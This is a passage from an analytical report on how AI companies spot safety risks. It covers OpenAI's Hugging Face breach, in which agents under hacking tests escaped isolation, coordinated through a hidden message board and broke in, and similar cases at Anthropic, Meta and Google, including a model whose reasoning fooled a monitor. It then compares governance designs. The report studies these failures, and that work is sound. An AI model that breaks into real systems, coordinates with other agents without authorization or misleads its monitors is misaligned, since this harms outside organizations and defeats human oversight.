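| July 17 | Staff learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in | They contacted it, as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data | Recognition |
| July 19–20 | Responders investigated a new alert and found credentials stolen from Hugging Face | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face | The break-in was already over |

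The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. One team knew, but OpenAI has not said which team it was or whether its members told anyone. As of July 5, the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board and of what the agents' communication meant, even though other responders had identified the board eight days earlier. People had noticed the same behavior twice in about a month without the knowledge reaching those who needed it, which fits the definition of an organizational blind spot better than a single missed sign would.

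The July 5 responders treated the problem as a security compromise. They revoked the agents' credentials, closed the flaws they had found and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but OpenAI had trained some of the models while the board existed, and repairing the software did not change what those models had learned. By July 8, agents were communicating with one another and reaching the internet again.

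OpenAI described its own lapse in two ways on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." In a summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have," admitting a failure rather than just a missed opportunity.

### A danger between safety and security

OpenAI concluded that behavior like this does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories." A security specialist who sees an agent take over a server will look for the flaw that let it in. An alignment specialist is more likely to ask why the agent tried and whether training encouraged it. OpenAI needed answers to both questions, and said that recognizing such behavior can take expertise from its alignment, safety, security and post-training teams. (Post-training is the later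 stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior.)

The label "convenience" had a similar effect at General Motors. OpenAI's responders had a more serious label, security incident, and they acted on it quickly. But under that label, the problem seemed to be over once they had secured the service.

This is evidence that a specialist team can see a problem too narrowly. It is weaker evidence against giving safety a single owner, because OpenAI had several specialist teams and seems to have lacked a reliable way to combine what they knew. The misses in May and June came before the July reorganization that put safety under research, so the reorganization can't have caused them. They also happened even though OpenAI had a head of Preparedness at the time.

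### Could something else explain the misses?

Responders may have found the signs hard to interpret. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert may only mean that the test is working. If such tests set off 200 alerts a month and one was a real escape, a responder who dismissed every alert would be right 99.5 percent of the time. Those odds could explain why responders would quickly dismiss an alert, but they investigated the one on June 27 and found that agents were using the internal service to move through the network. The team in May also saw agents break a clear restriction on internet access.

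Weak monitoring better explains what happened later. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but didn't use it on these tests. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident. Better monitoring could have prevented the week-long delay in discovering the break-in, but it would have made less difference on June 27, when a monitoring tool had already raised the alarm and people had investigated it.

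The gap in monitoring was also partly an organizational choice. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research, where it was running its most dangerous tests.

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to describing the attack as something an AI did on its own, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that switching off safeguards is a human decision. His point matters because OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software setup could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test. But OpenAI had removed protections to measure what the models could do, and relied on the isolated environment to contain them. That decision made warnings more important, but it doesn't explain why people failed to act on them.

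Haste may have contributed too. OpenAI resumed testing two days after responders discovered that agents had taken control of the service. Managers might have felt pressure to finish the tests or believed that the repairs were enough. David Robinson's complaint about rushed work makes the first explanation plausible, but he was writing about launches. OpenAI's account contains no evidence for either explanation.

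Poor communication between teams best explains why the July 5 leaders didn't know about the message board. OpenAI might have been able to fix this without reorganizing its teams. If OpenAI had required responders to search earlier alerts about the same test, they would probably have found the June 27 investigation. Veronica Root Martinez's argument for better routines at GM applies here.

### Did Anthropic, Meta and Google notice sooner?

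Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident. Within a day, its staff found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest case dated from April. An outside company, Irregular, had provided the test environments, and because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments were open to the internet without either company knowing. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

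Anthropic failed at the first step, which was to notice the evidence in its test transcripts. It generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of them. Its first search covered 141,006 runs, six of which involved a break-in. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1 percent of the runs, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been about 6 percent (1 − 0.99⁶). With a random 10 percent, it would have been about 47 percent.

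The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This criticism seems fair for the systems Anthropic had before July. Even its first search missed a fourth case, from January 2026, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, then found no other case as serious.

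In April, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide security project that took priority over other work where necessary, and the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic later admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), "What this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all." Even a central team with authority and plenty of staff can overlook a risk, as this one did. It had good reason to start with the systems that held customer data and the models, but the tests at Irregular were outside those systems, and someone at Anthropic needed to treat them as dangerous too.

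More monitoring would not have solved everything. Anthropic also uses automated checks to find flawed training exercises, including ones that reward a model for cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed exercises stayed in use too long. By spring 2026, the company was creating exercises faster than it could check them, which is clearer evidence of haste than OpenAI has provided. In April it paused changes to the exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them.

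Anthropic also changed its mind about what kind of failure it had found. In July it described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned about the evidence in a biased way. Anthropic now thinks its first explanation relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. In the most worrying case, the model's reasoning convinced one of Anthropic's newer monitors that the environment was simulated, so that monitor would have made a similar mistake.

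Meta reported a similar break-in at another company in August. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, which also worked with Anthropic. Meta has said little about who noticed the break-in, or when. But the two cases show that when several AI companies rely on the same outside specialist for testing, its mistakes can affect all of them at once.

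Google knew in July about three cases in which its models had entered real companies' systems. It did not disclose them until the Wall Street Journal asked, according to Willison (2026). Google said public disclosure wasn't warranted because the models had caused no harm and had stopped once they determined that the companies were real. Google chose not to disclose cases it knew about, so this was not a blind spot, but the decision could still leave other companies with one. Anthropic began its own search only after OpenAI went public.

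Four companies reported similar incidents within about two months, which makes it harder to blame any one company's structure. A more likely cause is a shared assumption that the tests were low-risk. Anthropic acknowledged that a hacking test with fictional targets can seem low-risk because nothing inside it is real, and OpenAI similarly relied on its isolated environment. But the assumption lasted longer at Anthropic because two organizations each misunderstood how the other had set up the tests, and at OpenAI because one group didn't know what another had found.

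### What did OpenAI change?

OpenAI is centralizing its response to incidents and adding rules for misaligned behavior to its existing response plan. The new rules are meant to settle three things that were unclear or missing before July:

- Which behavior staff must escalate, and how severe it is. The triggers include attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorized coordination between agents.
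- Which teams must take part in the response, including safety and security staff.
- Who can pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. OpenAI calls these "decision rights."

These changes address different parts of the failure. A rule about unauthorized coordination would have required someone to escalate the message board in June. If safety staff had been brought in on July 5, they might have asked what the models had learned. A clear rule about restarts would have made a specific person responsible for deciding whether to resume testing on July 7, though that person could still have made the same choice.

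OpenAI now also expects staff responding to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, on-call staff let the test continue because they judged that stopping wasn't required. The new rule will probably interrupt some harmless tests, and if that happens often, responders may become too quick to call alerts false, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did.

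EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that by November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of its models that involved tools. The company therefore has more ways to notice a problem and a central process for deciding what to do about it, which is different from making one team responsible for spotting every danger. But several of the triggers closely resemble what happened in July, and a new danger may not resemble them, just as the flattering version of GPT-4o didn't involve an escape or coordination with another model.

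People will still have to report some of what the monitors miss. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues in September. The process could give a team like the one in late May a clear place to send a warning. OpenAI hasn't said whether that team had nowhere to send one or didn't think it had seen anything worth reporting, and the new process would help much more with the first problem than the second.

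## How can central and shared responsibility be combined?

OpenAI had both safety specialists and engineers who saw signs of trouble before the Hugging Face break-in, so a company can employ both kinds of people and still lack a working hybrid of central and shared responsibility. It also has to settle who looks for which dangers, who receives warnings and who decides how to respond. The table shows how four hybrid designs assign these roles.

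| Design | Who looks | Who receives warnings | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines model | Operating managers, a risk department and internal auditors | Executives and the board | Operating managers and executives, under the board |
| Specialists placed at each site | A safety expert who works there | Senior specialists outside the site's management | Site managers, unless the specialists take the matter higher |
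| US Navy submarine safety program | Shipyards, local government overseers and headquarters | Technical and safety authorities | A program manager and two independent authorities |
| Representatives in product teams | Product staff with extra training | A central office | Product managers, within the central office's rules |

### The three lines model

The three lines model, in which each line is a line of defense, spread widely after the 2008 financial crisis, especially among banks. The first line builds or sells the product and manages the risks that come with it. The second, usually a risk or compliance department, helps the first and challenges its work. The third is internal audit, whose employees check the other two and report to the board. At the lunch company, the cooks would be the first line and the food-safety office the second. An internal auditor would check whether the office's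 checklist had left anything out, rather than test the rice herself.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) assigns each role at an AI company. Research leads and product managers would own the risks of their projects, and the executive in charge of research or technology would have final responsibility. A chief risk officer would lead the second line. Internal auditors would report to the board, whose outside members work part-time and otherwise depend on executives for information. Members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee probably depend on executives in the same way.

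Schuett also advises against giving second-line duties to an AI company's technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. If a company's large safety team mostly does research, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did, the company may have nobody responsible for checking its products, even though outsiders may assume that someone is.

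The model could reduce blind spots in two ways. Listing who is responsible for each risk can reveal risks that nobody is responsible for, or that two teams each think the other is handling. Auditors can then look for gaps in the list. Schuett thinks this would uncover some gaps at AI companies, but acknowledges there is no public data on how many AI incidents such gaps have caused.

Critics whom Schuett cites say that the second line is often too close to the people making money, or lacks the expertise to challenge them. It may also see only what the first line chooses to show it, much as NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle engineers. Another complaint is that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is." Wells Fargo had people in all three lines, but its sales violations continued for years.

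The model is popular, but its popularity is weak evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 percent of those who knew the model said their organization followed it, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. Some evidence exists for internal audit alone. A survey of 37 heads of internal audit at German multinationals found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units did. The audits may have reduced the risk, or they may only have made the managers feel better about it.

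AI companies had adopted little of the model by 2025, judging by what they published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and none described a central function that coordinated all the company's AI risk management. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, the gap most likely to leave a blind spot.

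Anthropic scored highest for having an executive risk officer, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether that officer made decisions or challenged other people's. The officer's duties included approving decisions to train or release models, and a person who approves a release can't also be an independent check on it. The scores are based on company documents, so a company would get a zero for auditors it employed but didn't mention. Schuett noted in 2022 that the big technology companies all seemed to have internal auditors, though they often neglected AI's risks to society.

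An auditor also has to choose what to audit. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they go out of date fastest. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of a major release about every 110 days, so roughly three models could come out between annual audits.

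Audits of the surrounding systems cost less and stay useful for longer. Such an audit might have caught the open internet connection in Anthropic's hacking tests. An auditor wouldn't have needed to understand Claude to ask Irregular, the outside testing company, for proof that the test environments were isolated. But the audit plan would have had to include Irregular.

### Specialists who work on site but answer elsewhere

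In a follow-up to their study of the oil and gas company, Monteiro and colleagues propose that safety experts work at the production sites but answer to senior specialists, through a chain of command that is separate from production and runs to the top of the company. An expert who works at a site can see what happens there every day, while an auditor visits from time to time.

For the lunch company, this would mean an inspector in every kitchen who reported to the head of the food-safety office. The inspector could throw out the rice without worrying about the kitchen manager's bonus. The eight reports of bad chicken would all reach the same office, which could trace them to one supplier. The design therefore addresses both the lack of independence and the failure to combine information. At Facility B, an on-site expert might also have asked why two pumps were enough when the plant normally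 had three.

But the inspector would now depend on the food-safety office for her pay and promotion, so she might be slow to point out that the office's checklist was wrong. Local safety managers at the oil and gas company hadn't questioned the faulty bolting procedure, and a stronger central reporting line could make such questions even rarer. Inspectors who had all trained in the same office might also miss the same things. And kitchen staff might tell her less if they thought everything they said went to head office.

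Monteiro and colleagues propose a design but don't test it. The closest evidence on results is the study of American construction projects that linked reporting outside the site to fewer accidents. This supports the independent chain of command, although companies that set one up may also take more care in other ways. Monteiro and colleagues say companies resist central control of risk and change their structure only after a major accident, so most evidence about such changes will come from companies that are being unusually careful after a recent disaster.

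OpenAI adopted half of this design in its July 2026 merger. It moved safety staff closer to the researchers, but the safety staff report through an executive who is also responsible for research.

### How does the US Navy keep submarines from sinking?

In 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during deep-diving tests off Cape Cod, killing all 129 people aboard. According to NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships, a pipe probably failed and flooded the engine room. Rear Admiral David Duryea said in The Day's *Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen* (2013) that within two months the Navy had developed a safety program called SUBSAFE.

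SUBSAFE divides authority among three parties. A program manager is responsible for the submarine, an independent technical authority controls the requirements, and an independent safety and quality authority checks that the submarine meets them. Duryea calls this a "separation of powers" in a presentation. Unlike the local managers at the onshore oil wells, a program manager who is behind schedule therefore can't relax a requirement alone. Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, who held the technical authority at the time, explained the program to Congress (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003).

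According to Schaffer, the shipyard or contractor, local government overseers and headquarters all check the same work. The Navy audits each submarine before it certifies the vessel for sea trials. It also audits the shipyards' policies and practices, which could reveal poor habits before they lead to defective welds. Everyone from entry-level workers to three-star admirals must take training each year and pass a test. The training may make workers less likely to stop looking for problems when someone else is checking, because it reminds them that they are part of the check.

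NASA (2002) listed the program's main features, including few exceptions to the rules, a central technical authority, and checks by both the managers doing the work and a separate organization. This interim report appeared about six weeks before the Columbia accident, too late to change much. A follow-up, NASA (2003), called for stronger independent safety organizations and other ways to raise differing opinions.

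Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear reactors from design to disposal, comes closer to having a single owner. Its director is an admiral with an eight-year term, who can outlast most of the people who might want a requirement relaxed. The Navy completed its first 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. If the true rate had been as high as one accident per 1,800 reactor-years, the chance of that would have been only about 5 percent. Accidents were therefore almost certainly rare, though the record doesn't show why.

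SUBSAFE has a similar record. As of 2013, the Navy had never lost a submarine certified under the program. It did lose the uncertified USS Scorpion in 1968, but the Navy has said that SUBSAFE would not have prevented that loss. The program focuses narrowly on keeping water out and getting a flooded submarine back to the surface, and a submarine can be lost in other ways. There is also no otherwise identical navy without SUBSAFE to compare against.

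AI companies would struggle to copy the program because it depends on knowing what to check. An inspector can test a weld against a written standard, but nobody has an equally clear standard for how much a chatbot may flatter its users. SUBSAFE mainly makes sure that people do what the Navy already knows is necessary. It suits dangers that somebody can look for, such as an open internet connection in a hacking test. Someone in the technical authority would first have to recognize any danger that no written requirement covers.

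The Navy doesn't treat its record as proof that it is safe. In another Navy presentation, Eccles lists ignorance and arrogance among the program's challenges, and NAVSEA quotes a warning that complacency leads to "another tragedy." The Baker panel gave BP a similar warning.

### Representatives in product teams

A cheaper approach is to train people who already work on the product. Microsoft, for example, has combined a central Office of Responsible AI with trained "champions" in its product and engineering groups. Champions are usually engineers or managers who take on the role alongside another job. They know the product well and can tell the central office when something looks wrong.

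MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* asked 12 experts on responsible AI (RAI) whether a specific function should manage it centrally. Half agreed, but 11 of the 12 described a mixture of central and shared management in their comments. A researcher at Intel said that the company's central council reviews projects throughout development, and that champions in the business units are a useful addition. These are informed opinions rather than evidence of results, and several of the experts had jobs in responsible AI.

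The article also warns that a central team can become a bottleneck if it covers every use of AI in a company. If it covers only recognized AI projects, it may miss risks from other uses, such as an employee sorting job applications with a chatbot. A champion in that employee's department might notice, but only if the champion's training covered more than the recognized projects.

Like a specialist placed on site, a champion sees the work while it can still change. But the champion usually reports to the product manager, so raising a concern may mean delaying the launch that the champion's own bonus depends on. The champion also has less expertise and time than a specialist. However, colleagues may find it easier to mention a vague worry to someone they have lunch with than to an inspector from head office. The American privacy officers who relied on networks of champions thought the networks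 worked well.

A network also needs a clear route for warnings. Stelling and colleagues rated Microsoft's framework highest of the 12 for naming who owned each risk, at 75 percent, but gave it 10 percent or less for escalation procedures. The framework covers catastrophic risks, so Microsoft may have described its procedures for other risks elsewhere. Still, an engineer who knows which executive owns a risk may not know what to do about a small, uncertain sign of it.

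### What does the EU code require?

The European Union's guidance for AI companies includes something very close to the three lines model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations. Commitment 8 of the chapter divides responsibility for the risks into four parts.

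| Responsibility | Who has it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces risks |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run research or products | Conduct risk assessments, and help and check the owners |
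| Assurance | A head of internal audit or someone similar, with outside help as appropriate | Tell the board or other independent body whether the rest is adequate |

The Commission presumes that a company has met the requirement to define clear responsibilities if it follows this pattern, as appropriate for its risks. Companies can use other arrangements that suit their structure, and smaller companies can use simpler ones. The code also covers money, staff, computing power and access to information for the people with these jobs. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reports that lead to appropriate action.

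The rule about support and monitoring matters most for OpenAI, which wrote its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet the code. Under this rule, the executive who monitors risk management must not also be responsible for research. Mia Glaese, as vice president of research and safety, seems not to qualify. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, might qualify if OpenAI counts her as executive management, but she reports to Glaese. OpenAI could also name someone else or defend a different arrangement, so the merger alone doesn't show that it is breaking the rules.

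The code seems to account for how a company can lose track of warnings. It says that information leading up to a serious incident is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented," and therefore calls for companies to keep track of it beforehand. But the four responsibilities apply only to systemic risks, so a company might still have no one responsible for a harm such as a chatbot making teenagers slightly lonelier.

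The code remains voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. A company may withdraw its signature at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the Commission's AI Office will review the code at least every two years. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office has also opened a confidential channel where people who work with AI companies can report suspected violations if their concerns are ignored internally.

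Regulators have begun enforcement by questioning companies. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risks. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

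Companies may still be unsure what Commitment 8 means. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 28, 2026) offers a legal interpretation and a detailed checklist, and finds that the definition of the four responsibilities most needs clarification. It is much too early to know whether companies that follow the code notice more risks. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that independent checks at AI companies went beyond particular models and security controls to cover how the companies governed themselves.

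### A worked example

Nobody has compared these designs directly, but an example with invented numbers can show what the comparison depends on. Suppose a company faces 100 equally serious risks, and a central team is responsible for 60 of them. The team catches 90 percent of those 60 and 5 percent of the other 40. A risk counts as caught if someone recognizes it and the company acts on it.

The distributed version has no central team, but three line teams can see each risk. Each team independently has a 40 percent chance of recognizing it, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4 percent. Managers act on 60 percent of the risks that someone recognizes.

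In the hybrid version, the central team remains responsible for its 60 risks. The line teams watch for the other 40 and report them to a named person, who acts on 80 percent of the reports. For simplicity, the hybrid rows below leave out the few risks the central team catches outside its remit, which would add about one point.

| Arrangement | Arithmetic | Risks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Central team only | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 | 56% |
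| Line teams only | (1 − 0.6³) × 0.6 | 47% |
| Line teams only, all with the same blind spots | 0.4 × 0.6 | 24% |
| Hybrid | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6³) × 0.8 | 79% |
| Hybrid, but each line team's recognition falls to 15% | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.85³) × 0.8 | 66% |

The central team's lead over the line teams is fragile. The line teams would catch more risks if managers acted on more than about 71 percent of the risks those teams recognized, or if the central team's remit covered less than about half of the risks. But if all three line teams had the same blind spots, they would recognize only 40 percent of the risks and would catch fewer than the central team even if managers acted on every warning.

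The hybrid comes first largely because the example is set up so that it keeps nearly everything the central team catches and adds the line teams' reports. Even if the line teams were inattentive and all had the same blind spots, it would catch 59 percent, slightly more than the central team alone. The hybrid could still do worse than the central team alone if handling reports distracted the central team from its own work. With attentive, independent line teams, the central team's success rate within its remit would have to fall from 90 percent to about 52 percent before that happened. With inattentive line teams that share blind spots, a fall to 85 percent would be enough.

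Differences in what the line teams notice matter about as much as their alertness. If all three teams had the same blind spots, the hybrid would catch 67 percent of risks, almost the same as when each team's recognition falls to 15 percent. The person named to receive reports matters somewhat less. If that person acted on only 60 percent of them, the hybrid would catch 73 percent. Widening the central team's remit from 60 risks to 70 would add more than eight percentage points if the team worked alone but less than three in the hybrid, because the line teams already catch many of the extra risks.

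The totals count all risks equally, but some are more serious than others. TEPCO's central list of risks left out a severe nuclear accident. Suppose the worst risk in the example is one of the 40 outside the central team's remit. The central team alone has a 5 percent chance of catching it, the line teams alone have a 47 percent chance, and the hybrid has a 63 percent chance. But if having a central team makes the line teams inattentive, the hybrid's chance falls to 31 percent. The example company would then catch more risks overall than it would without a central team, but it would be more likely to miss the worst one.
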